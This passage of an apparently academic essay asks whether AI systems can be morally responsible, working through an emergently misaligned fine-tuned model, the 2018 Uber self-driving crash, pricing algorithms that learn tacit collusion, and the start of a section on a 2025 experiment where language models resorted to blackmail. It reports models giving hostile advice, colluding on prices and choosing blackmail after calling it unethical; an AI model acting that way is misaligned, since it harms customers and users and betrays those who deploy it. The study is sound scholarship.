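John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) gives a more precise account of what an agent must be able to do. It assesses the process that actually produced the conduct, which in Frankfurt's example is Jones's own deliberation and not Black's unused plan. This process must be "moderately reasons-responsive", which has two parts. It must be *receptive*, meaning that an agent acting on it would recognise reasons to act differently in a range of situations, including some moral reasons, and in a pattern that makes sense. A man who would stop shoplifting to avoid a £100 fine but not a £1,000 fine fails this test. The process must also be *reactive*, meaning that in at least one situation with a good enough reason to act differently, it would lead the agent to do so for that reason.

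A manipulator could implant a process that responds well to reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Fischer's view among those that face problems with manipulation. Fischer and Ravizza therefore also require that the process be the agent's own. She must have come to see herself, based on evidence, as the source of her actions and as a fair target of other people's praise and blame.

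In the control run, a good reason for the flawed code made a large difference. Because the run compared two models after different training, this is evidence that the training was sensitive to the reason. It doesn't show whether a finished model responds to reasons. To test that, one could ask a finished model for login code, then add that a hospital will use the code, and see whether the flaws disappear.

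There is some evidence that the model is receptive to reasons. It could recognise insecure code as insecure, and it refused when the researchers asked for a napalm recipe. But it could also answer the same question decently one time and viciously another, with no change in the reasons. Li and colleagues found that rephrasing a prompt or adding random text to it changed how evil the answers were, though neither change is a reason to be crueller. People are inconsistent too, and Fischer and Ravizza require very little reactivity, so the model may come close to moderate responsiveness on some topics.

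A model's rating of its own alignment as 40 out of 100 falls far short of showing that its values are its own. The rating is a description, and a person could give the same description of somebody else. Such descriptions are also not always reliable. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fine-tuned one model on six datasets and found that the reliability of its self-reports depended on the subject of the training.

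### Consciousness and the comparison with companies

Some philosophers think all of this is irrelevant because machines are not conscious. Courtenage quotes Carissa Véliz, who calls algorithms "moral zombies" and says that because they lack sentience, they lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. On this view, if nothing has ever hurt a language model, it does not understand what is bad about being poisoned, even though it can explain at length why poisoning is wrong.

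Véliz claims that consciousness is necessary for responsibility. Courtenage replies that it is not sufficient, since young children and people with dementia are conscious and we do not usually hold them responsible. This is true, but it does not contradict Véliz's claim. Courtenage's more relevant reply is that when a company pours sewage into a river, we blame and boycott the company, although we know that the company itself feels nothing. Our ordinary practice therefore does not treat consciousness as necessary for responsibility.

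Companies, however, are made up of conscious people. Courtenage mentions the philosopher Stephanie Collins, who requires a kind of conscious moral self-awareness and thinks a company can have it through its members. He can hardly object, because he relies on the same members to explain why a company is free and a machine is not. If members can supply a company's free will, they can presumably supply its moral understanding too, so the example no longer shows that something without any consciousness could be responsible.

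Hakli and Mäkelä reject the example. They argue that it is unfair to hold a group responsible in its own right, because its members decide its purpose and how it makes decisions, and carry out everything it does. They think robots are more independent than companies in one respect, since a finished robot can act without people continuously controlling it. The comparison with companies therefore does not refute Véliz, though it does not show that she is right either. A language model's answers can be evidence about its moral knowledge, but they do not reveal whether it feels anything.

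### Would the model be to blame for bad advice?

Suppose the fine-tuned model advises a bored user to take some expired medication, and she does so and falls ill. The model meets the causal relevancy condition because its advice, her willingness to follow it and the pills in her cupboard were together enough to make her ill, and the other two would not have been enough without the advice. Her decision was also a cause. If she had swallowed the pills before reading the answer, the advice would not have caused her illness.

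The model also meets the avoidance-opportunity condition, if we count it as a player at all. It could have suggested a walk without sacrificing anything, and would then have been much less likely to contribute to an illness. Fine-tuning had made bad advice more likely, but an inclination to give it is no excuse under this condition. It is also more reasonable to demand better of this model than of Voyager, whose software never prompted it to consider other players. A chatbot's job is to give people suitable answers, and GPT-4o nearly always did so before the fine-tuning.

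The model does not meet the agency condition, because it never assessed its hostile values, could not give them up when it had reason to, and expressed them partly by chance. This conclusion does not depend on the fact that people made the model, or on whether they planned its values. A later system might be able to examine its values over months, reject some and stand by the rest. Hakli and Mäkelä would still say that its engineered history disqualified it, but they would then have to explain why a mercenary's upbringing does not disqualify him.

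## The 2018 Uber crash: what did the car's software cause?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software has a weak claim to agency, but the crash is a good test of the causal relevancy and avoidance-opportunity conditions because investigators could work out to a fraction of a second what the car did and what might have prevented the crash.

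### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to prevent more of them and does not assign blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence of events from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Prediction or action |
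|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | standing still and moving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
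| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path; one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | wait ends; alarm and gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The software tracked Herzberg throughout but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one and treated her as a new object, which it usually assumed was standing still. If it kept a label long enough to record some movement, it predicted her path from that movement and the typical goal of that kind of object. For a car or bicycle in a traffic lane, the typical goal was to continue along the lane. For four seconds, the software therefore predicted that Herzberg, who was walking across the road, would either stay still or travel along it beside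 the car. Its designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among pedestrians' goals, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect that some people would do this.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an emergency, which the designers had defined as a situation where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than a set rate. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It gave her no alarm during the wait. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision then, the software would brake. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, because the designers had ruled out hard braking merely to soften an impact. Uber said it had introduced the wait because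 false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres.

Volvo had also equipped the car with an automatic emergency brake that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car could not rank their braking commands if they conflicted.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the software's status, but the tablet's records showed no interaction. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

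Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from another county, reviewed the case first because the local office had worked with Uber. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons, and asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide, LAist reports. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

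### Three safeguards that all failed

A small causal model shows how the failures fit together. Let *H* stand for Herzberg being in the car's path. Let *S*, *D* and *E* stand for the software, the driver and the emergency brake each stopping the car in time. The collision *C* then has the equation

*C* = *H* and not *S* and not *D* and not *E*.

All four conditions on the right held, and together they guaranteed the collision. If we remove any one of them, the other three no longer guarantee it, so each failure passes the NESS test. The everyday test gives the same result, because the collision would not have happened if any one safeguard had worked. This differs from Two Snipers, where either shot was enough to kill.

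The equation assumes that each safeguard could have prevented the collision on its own, and the evidence for this is good but not perfect. In Uber's simulation, its September 2018 software classified Herzberg correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Volvo simulated its emergency brake with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and the car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so *E* is the least certain of the three.

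The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. Under the NESS test, all of these failures are equally causes.

### The designers' decisions and Uber's safety practices

The NESS test becomes more useful when we ask why the software failed. By the time it registered an emergency, the one-second wait and the braking limits were each enough to prevent the car from stopping in time. Braking at once within the limits would not have prevented the collision, and after the wait no amount of braking could have. Without either the wait or the limits, the car might just have stopped in time. The road surface allowed a deceleration of about 0.92 g, which stops a car travelling at 43 mph in about 21 metres, and Herzberg was roughly 22 metres away. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so it would have been very close.

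Suppose that it would have been enough. Removing only the wait, or only the limits, would then have changed nothing, so neither decision caused the collision under the everyday test. Both caused it under the NESS test, because each was enough to rule out a late stop without the other. The two decisions are therefore like the snipers' two shots.

The rule against braking hard just to soften an impact applied only when the software could no longer prevent a collision, so it was not a cause of the collision. But together with the wait, it may have been a cause of Herzberg's death, because people are more likely to survive a slower impact. Whether a decision counts as a cause can therefore depend on which outcome is in question.

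Uber's safety practices are further removed from the crash. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera faced each driver, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. Those it checked between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones, and it dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings. A colleague in the next seat might have seen Herzberg or objected to the television programme, and a warning might have made Vasquez put the phone away. If either would have kept her eyes on the road, its absence was a cause of the crash. But the NESS test requires conditions that guarantee the outcome, and nobody can be sure how Vasquez would have behaved.

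Other conditions also count as causes. Herzberg crossed at night where signs directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs. Arizona let companies test such cars with very little oversight. The brick pattern on the central reservation, which the city later replaced with rocks, was also a cause if it encouraged her to cross there because it looked like a footpath.

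### Causing harm by doing nothing

Most of the items on this list are omissions, and it is hard to limit which omissions count as causes. Another motorist could have sounded a horn, and a police officer could have been standing at the roadside. Braham and van Hees would exclude such people by not making them players, as they exclude the Queen of England in the example of the neglected plant.

Counting only omissions by someone whose job it was to act would include Vasquez and exclude the passing motorist, but a company could then prevent its product from ever being a cause by assigning every difficult task to a human. Uber decided who had which job, and its rules gave emergencies mainly to the safety driver. The software's failure to brake hard in the last second would therefore not count as an omission, because hard braking was Vasquez's job.

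Besides failing to brake, the software steered the car and held it at about 44 mph. That driving, together with Herzberg's walking and the lack of any intervention, was enough for the collision, and the other conditions would not have been enough without it. The software was therefore a cause through its driving, whether or not its failure to brake was also a cause. Volvo's own emergency braking system did nothing, and its inactivity matters mainly because someone at Uber chose to switch it off.

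### Two ways to list the software's options

To apply the avoidance-opportunity condition to the software, we have to know what its alternatives were.

If we start the game 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software's design allowed it only to wait and then either brake within the limits or slow the car gradually. Neither would have prevented the collision, so no option had a higher avoidance potential than any other. The software would not count as a cause in this game either, because Vasquez's inaction and the disabled brake guaranteed the collision whatever the software did within its limits. The causal model gives a different answer because it lets us set "the software stops the car" to true, whether or not the software could have done so.

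If we start the game at first detection, the software had a real alternative. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away, and braking within the limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres. Nothing in the design prevented the software from slowing the car, and it was doing so slightly before the impact because the route included a right turn at the next junction.

In those earlier seconds, the software did not predict that slowing down was necessary. If we treat its predictions as beliefs, it failed Beckers's belief condition while it could still have avoided the collision. By the time it predicted a collision, its design no longer allowed any action that would have prevented one. So it never had the necessary belief and a permitted way to avoid the collision at the same time.

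If its designers had built it differently, the software could have braked at full force, remembered where Herzberg had been and expected her to cross. But only the designers could choose those options. A drunk driver who cannot brake in time is still to blame, because she chose to drink before driving. The software made no earlier choice of this kind, and it lacked those options because of decisions made by Uber's engineers.

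The engineers had eligible alternatives. Uber could have kept a second person in the car, driven more slowly, or changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking stayed enabled. It had done all three when it returned to public roads nine months after the crash. The engineers' concern about needless hard braking was still reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking.

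Vasquez also had an eligible alternative, which was to watch the road. The NTSB points out that people are very poor at monitoring automatic systems, especially ones that rarely fail. This may excuse an operator whose mind wanders, but it is a weaker excuse for one who has a television programme playing.

### Is a changing label a choice?

The software labelled Herzberg a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. These errors were more like misperceptions than wrong choices. A person who mistakes a bin bag for a dog at dusk does not choose to see a dog. List's approach supports this view, because we learn nothing by saying that the software labelled Herzberg a bicycle in order to achieve something.

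The trained classifier also fails Kenton and colleagues' causal test of agency. If Uber had changed what the car did on detecting a bicycle, the classifier would presumably still have given the same sensor readings the same label.

The software that planned the car's movements comes closer to choosing. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass Herzberg on the right, and 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It makes sense to say that it selected this path to avoid an obstacle, much as a chess program selects a move to save its queen. But the planner could use only the labels and predictions it received.

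We sometimes blame people for mistakes of perception because they could have responded to their own uncertainty. A driver who cannot tell whether the shape ahead is a car or a cyclist knows she cannot tell, and can slow down until she finds out. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that Uber's software treated repeated changes of label as a warning. Engineers could have written a rule to slow the car in such cases, although it would have caused more false alarms. So the software's failure to respond to uncertainty also resulted from a decision people made.

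### The jury in Benavides v. Tesla

A later case shows how a court deals with several causes. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires constant supervision. McGee had pressed the accelerator and was travelling at 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached for it. He ran a stop sign and hit a parked car, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was badly injured. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the parked car and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brake.

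The case against Tesla was largely about omissions. An expert for the victims' side attributed the crash to the company's "failure to do even one of a number of things". Tesla could, for example, have restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for, or locked McGee out for a week after repeated warnings. In three months, the car had suspended Autopilot 23 times because he was not paying attention, and he had often restored it by pulling over and briefly putting the car in park.

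Tesla replied that its automatic brake was designed only for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. This raises the problem of option sets again. The reply may excuse the software, but it excuses Tesla only if it was reasonable to leave out braking for the side of a parked vehicle. Supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that such braking was not standard in 2019 and could make cars stop for hazards that did not exist. The victims' lawyers pointed out that General Motors already prevented drivers from using its system on unsuitable roads. Braham and van Hees would call this a dispute about which alternatives were eligible.

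In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). McGee had already settled and was not a defendant. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury set compensation at $59 million and $70 million, and Tesla owed more than $42 million of this after McGee's share was deducted. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

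Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). She refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

### Why the conditions do not give percentages

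The judge in the Tesla case noted that an injury can have several legal causes, none of which has to be the main one. Braham and van Hees would agree, but each party either meets their conditions or doesn't, so the conditions can't be used to divide responsibility 67 to 33.

If we took shares from the causal model of the Tempe crash, they would depend on how the modeller chose the variables. The model contains three failed safeguards, so equal division would give Vasquez a third. But a modeller could just as well replace the software's failure with two variables, one for the wrong labels and one for the discarded positions. Vasquez's share would then drop to a quarter, although her conduct had not changed.

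Probabilities do not solve the problem either. If Volvo's 20 variations were equally likely, its emergency brake would have prevented the collision with a probability of 0.85, given that the other safeguards failed. Suppose an attentive Vasquez would have prevented it with a probability of 0.9. These figures add up to 1.75, and Beckers's degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1 either. Dividing each figure by the total would give shares of about 49 and 51 per cent, but adding a third culprit would then reduce both shares, even though Uber and Vasquez had behaved no better.

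A jury has to make the shares of fault add up to 100 percent because it is dividing a fixed sum of compensation, but blame is not a fixed sum. The punitive damages come closer to measuring blame, since the court told the jury to consider what Tesla knew about the danger and how serious its misconduct was, as well as what it could afford to pay. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contrasts the $200 million in punitive damages with the jury's finding that McGee was mainly at fault. The award may be excessive for other reasons, but a jury can consistently blame McGee more and still blame Tesla severely. The jury divided all the fault between the driver and the company and gave the car's software no separate share.

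### Was Uber's software to blame?

Uber's software did not meet the agency condition. Its planner selected paths, but the software could not reflect on what it was doing or recognise a moral reason to slow down. Voyager came closer to meeting the condition because it set its own tasks, which Uber's software did not do.

The car's software clearly met the causal relevancy condition over the whole 5.6 seconds, because its driving passes the NESS test. Vasquez's conduct and several decisions at Uber also pass it, so passing is weak evidence of blame.

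The software met the avoidance-opportunity condition only formally. It could have slowed the car in the earlier seconds, but demanding this would be unreasonable because its predictions gave no reason to slow down. In the last 1.2 seconds, it had no permitted way to prevent the collision.

The software was therefore not morally responsible for the collision. That does not create a responsibility gap, because Vasquez could have watched the road and the people who ran Uber's tests could have made the tests safer. To determine which Uber employees could have made which changes, we would need more evidence about who knew of the risks and who had the authority to act.

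## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Unlike Uber's software, which caused harm while following rules its engineers had written, pricing algorithms can cause harm by following rules they learned from each other. When two shops let software set their prices, each program may adapt to the other until both charge high prices, although nobody told them to and they exchanged no messages. Economists call this tacit collusion. Customers pay more than they would if the shops competed, but it is hard to tell what each program contributed, because prices may stay high partly because of how each program would react to a price cut that never happens.

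### How two programs learn to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers of similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every round, the sellers' programs each chose one of 15 prices at the same time, and customers then decided what to buy. If only the current round mattered, prices would settle at the competitive price of about 1.47, where neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both shops would charge the monopoly price of about 1.92. The programs started with no information about demand.

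Each program uses a method called Q-learning, which fills in a table. The table has a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices that the sellers could have charged in the last round, and a column for each price the program could charge next. Each entry estimates the total profit that would follow, with later profits counting for a little less. After every round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

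new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value in the next row).

In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. Suppose the old value is 5, the program earns 0.3, and the best value in the next row is 6. The new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15.

At first, the program picks prices at random. It gradually does this less often, until it always picks the price with the highest value in the current row. Since the row depends on the last prices, the program can learn to charge one price after its rival has kept its price steady and another after its rival has cut it. The program's choices usually take hundreds of thousands of rounds to stabilize.

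Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain, where 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit. The gain was 85 per cent in the main experiment, 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. It nearly disappeared when the programs gave little weight to future profits or could not take past prices into account.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both prices usually climbed back within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's total profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, and that this kept prices high.

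### Is it really punishment?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and saw the same drop and recovery. But when they forced one program to *raise* its price, the other usually responded with a similar cut. In nine pairs out of ten, the two tables led back to the same prices from every starting point, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance.

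They also calculated the most profitable plan against each partner's finished table. On average, it would have earned 17.5 per cent more than the program was earning. A single cut followed by a return to the old price would not have raised profit, but a well-planned series of prices often would have. The programs had never found such plans because they had stopped experimenting. Calvano and colleagues had offered evidence that the recovery was not purely mechanical. After a small forced cut, both programs cut further before recovering, which does look more like punishment than drift. But if a more profitable plan was available, punishment cannot fully explain why the programs did not follow it.

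Both teams found that high prices depended on the programs having trained together. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. The programs were still learning, and most of the gain returned in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off before exchanging partners, and prices stayed much closer to the competitive level.

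### Language models as sellers

Language models can keep prices high without such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. The prompt asked for the highest long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Each copy saw recent prices and its own sales, and wrote short plans for its next turn. Prices rose well above the competitive level. They were lower, but still above that level, when the prompt added that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales. When the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in 2026, the average price was 1.79.

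Some of the plans mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier rounds, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set prices again. Its prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much.

Results vary greatly with the model and the set-up. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini sellers 72 per cent and DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers. Profit is a poor guide to which model contributed most to the harm, because in mixed markets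 Gemini did most to raise prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two far-sighted DeepSeek sellers charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. The excess fell to 10 per cent when one of them pursued only immediate profit, and to 3 per cent with five far-sighted sellers. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that models kept prices high when the software showed them the full list of past prices and they set a new price every round. Models that worked from summaries, and gave a set of probabilities every 25 rounds, moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves.

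### Do the simulations carry over to real markets?

One doubt is whether pricing algorithms could learn to collude quickly enough in a real market. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that the learning in Calvano's simulations would take dozens of years in a real market, while field evidence suggests a couple of years. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the experiments with new partners suggest that much of what it learned would not carry over to the market. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also calls live Q-learning impractical, though it cites a survey in which 27 per cent of companies selling repricing software said that their algorithms teach themselves.

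Q-learning may also be atypical. Bichler and colleagues paired seven other learning programs in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Prices ended near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings.

Evidence from real shops shows that pricing software can raise prices, but not how it does so. Lee describes a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins in local markets with two stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits tacit collusion, but the researchers could not make one station cut its price to see how the other's software would respond. The simulations are therefore good evidence that high prices can arise without instructions, but weaker evidence about how often this happens.

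### Two sellers and two rounds

To apply Braham and van Hees's conditions, suppose that programs A and B sell the same product and each can charge a high or a low price. Customers overpay in a round only if both prices are high, because otherwise they can buy from the cheaper seller. If both prices are high, each seller earns 10. If both are low, each earns 6. If only one is low, the cheaper seller earns 12 and the other earns 3.

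Each program charges the high price unless the other charged the low price in the previous round, in which case it charges the low price too. In two rounds from the middle of a long series, each program charges the high price both times and earns 10 per round, for a total of 20. If B had cut its price in round 1, it would have earned 12 in that round. A would then have cut its own price in round 2, leaving B with at most 6, for a total of at most 18. If A never retaliated, B could have cut its price once, gone back to the high price, and earned 12 + 10 = 22. A's threat to retaliate therefore makes the price cut unprofitable for B, even though A never carries it out.

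A's and B's high prices in round 2 together guaranteed that customers would overpay in that round, and neither price would have guaranteed it alone. Each price is therefore a cause of the overpayment under the NESS test. Evidence that high prices depend on both programs together does not excuse either one.

### When an unused threat is a cause

The threat is harder to judge because it is a conditional strategy, like the second assassin's plan to shoot only if the first has not given the poison. Braham and van Hees warn that the NESS test wrongly counts the second assassin as a cause even though he never fires, so they would apply the test only to what people actually did.

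If we do the same for the two sellers, we keep the high prices as causes and drop the threats. That seems right for the assassin but possibly wrong for the sellers. The poison killed the victim without any help from the second assassin's plan. But a seller's plan to retaliate, even if never carried out, may influence the other seller's price, and if it does, it can be a cause.

Whether it does so here depends on whether the programs are still learning. B has no access to A's table, so it can learn about A's retaliation only by cutting its own price, perhaps at random during training, and then earning less when A cuts too. Those earlier price cuts by A are ordinary events, and the NESS test can treat them as causes of what B learned.

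Suppose training has ended and both tables are fixed. We then secretly edit A's table so that A would no longer retaliate. In the next round, B looks up the same row as before and charges the same high price. A's threat is therefore not a cause of the current prices, even if A's earlier retaliation was. If B is instead still learning and occasionally tries a lower price, it will learn that price cuts are now profitable, and its price may fall. If it does, the threat was helping to keep it high.

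A language model may avoid a price war without having experienced one. If B's plan includes the prediction that a price cut would start a price war, B may keep its price high even if A would never have retaliated. The expectation is then a cause of B's price, but A's threat is not. Fish and colleagues showed that implanting such an expectation raises prices, but they could not identify what in the model's training had produced it.

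### The policy or the training?

A program's policy is its complete set of responses, which for a Q-learning program is the finished table. Beckers objects that strategies are not events, which might suggest that only the training events, and not the policy, can be causes. The 2009 draft treats the *enactment* of a strategy as the cause, which avoids part of this difficulty. A pricing program enacts its policy every time it looks up a price and charges it.

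The table can also belong to a NESS set, because the test applies to conditions as well as sudden events. Dry wood, for example, helps make a forest fire possible even if it has been dry for weeks. Both the table and the training can be causes, since the training produced the table and the table produces the price. To change tomorrow's price, however, we have to change the table, and learning more about the training would not do that by itself.

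Which training events count as causes depends on the outcome we ask about. Calvano and colleagues ran the same experiment 1,000 times with different random choices. The programs nearly always ended up with high prices, but the exact prices varied between runs. One random price cut early in training might therefore explain why a pair settled at 1.78 instead of 1.82, but the price would almost certainly have been high without it.

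The two programs also influence each other. A's price in one round changes an entry in B's table, which may change B's later prices, and those change A's table. Each change comes after the one that produced it, so the influence is not circular. Because of this mutual influence, however, the verdict depends on where the game begins, as it did for the committee member who voted against a bad decision. If the game begins after training, B's readiness to retaliate is a fact about A's situation, but if it begins with the first round of training, A's own prices helped to create that readiness.

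### What the rival might have done

To compare A's options, we need to know which of B's responses were possible. In the 2009 draft, Braham and van Hees count a response as feasible if it is part of some equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. This rules out very little when sellers compete repeatedly, because repeated games can have equilibria with prices anywhere from competitive to near-monopoly levels. The later version of the theory uses probabilities, which change as B learns.

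For each of three courses of action for A, the table gives the avoidance potential, which is the probability that A will not be a cause of customers overpaying in round 2.

| B's behaviour | A charges high twice | A cuts once, then charges high | A charges low twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| picks high or low at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| always charges high | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| charges high unless A has just cut | 0 | 1 | 1 |

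Early in training, B's prices are random, so a single cut by A does nothing for customers in the next round. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* makes the related point that a program cannot learn to collude with a rival that prices at random, because such a rival does not punish cuts. Once B has learned to retaliate, a single cut by A is enough to bring B's price down in round 2, which makes the cut costly for A but useful to customers.

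If A's only eligible alternative were to cut its price once, A could therefore meet the avoidance-opportunity condition against a retaliating rival but fail it against a rival that always charged the high price. If we may also require A to charge the low price twice, A had a better option in every row.

It is less clear whether we may demand this. Low prices would not ruin the seller. In the example, A would earn 18 instead of 20, and in Calvano's market the competitive price still leaves a margin of about 47 per cent. But competition authorities usually pursue explicit agreements and tolerate a shopkeeper who keeps her prices up because she expects the shop across the road to match any cut. It seems reasonable to demand more of someone selling insulin than of someone selling concert T-shirts.

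### Could the program still have cut its price?

All 15 prices remain in the table after training, and Braham and van Hees do not count an agent's own inclinations as limits on its options. Under their rule, the low price was still available to the program.

In practice, a Q-learning program that has stopped experimenting will not be the first to cut its price. It can charge lower prices, and does when its rival does, but while both prices stay high it looks up the same row of its table and chooses the same price. The entries for lower prices may also be wrong, because the program tried them only a few times, and mostly while its rival was still behaving differently. Unlike a shopkeeper, the program has no step at which it could consider what would happen if it charged less.

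The program also fails Beckers's belief condition. Its table contains estimates of its own profit but not of whether customers will overpay. One could try to infer whether they will overpay from the profit estimates, but the program does not.

A language model can reach a low price more easily. The language-model sellers studied by Fish and colleagues sometimes wrote plans to undercut their competitor, and changing a sentence in the prompt was enough to lower their prices. So the model could describe cutting its price as an option, and sometimes chose to do it.

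### Who is to blame for the high prices?

A Q-learning program does not meet the agency condition. While it is learning, it comes close to passing Kenton and colleagues' causal test, because it would adjust its prices if customers began to respond differently. But nothing in its table represents a moral reason, such as the fact that some customers cannot afford the product. A language model can discuss such reasons. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion, it said no and called price-fixing illegal and unethical. Yet GPT-4 sellers kept prices high without being asked to, and they do not meet the condition either, because there is little sign that concern for customers guided their pricing.

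Both kinds of program meet the causal relevancy condition, because each seller's high price was a necessary part of what made customers overpay. A program's threat to retaliate also contributed, but only if its rival had learned, or was still learning, from that program's retaliation.

The Q-learning program meets the avoidance-opportunity condition only in form, because it could have charged lower prices but could not consider doing so for the customers' sake. The language model comes closer to meeting the condition in substance, since it could plan a price cut and carry it out. If the language model were an agent, we would still have to ask whether we could reasonably demand that it give up the extra profit.

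Neither program is morally responsible, and there may be a real responsibility gap here. A shopkeeper who asked a language model to maximise her profit in 2023 may have had no reason to expect tacit collusion, and the model's developers may not have expected it either. That excuse is weaker now, because a company that sells pricing software can run it against copies of itself and other programs, see where prices settle, and change the prompt or the training if they settle too high. Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department told companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

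## Blackmail in a simulated company: was there a reasonable alternative?

Unlike the Q-learning sellers, the language models in a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could consider alternatives. They wrote out their reasoning before they acted, and one wrote that its plan was unethical and then carried it out. The experiment therefore suits the avoidance-opportunity condition better than any case so far, because the open question is whether anyone could reasonably have demanded that the models act differently.

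### The 5 p.m. wipe

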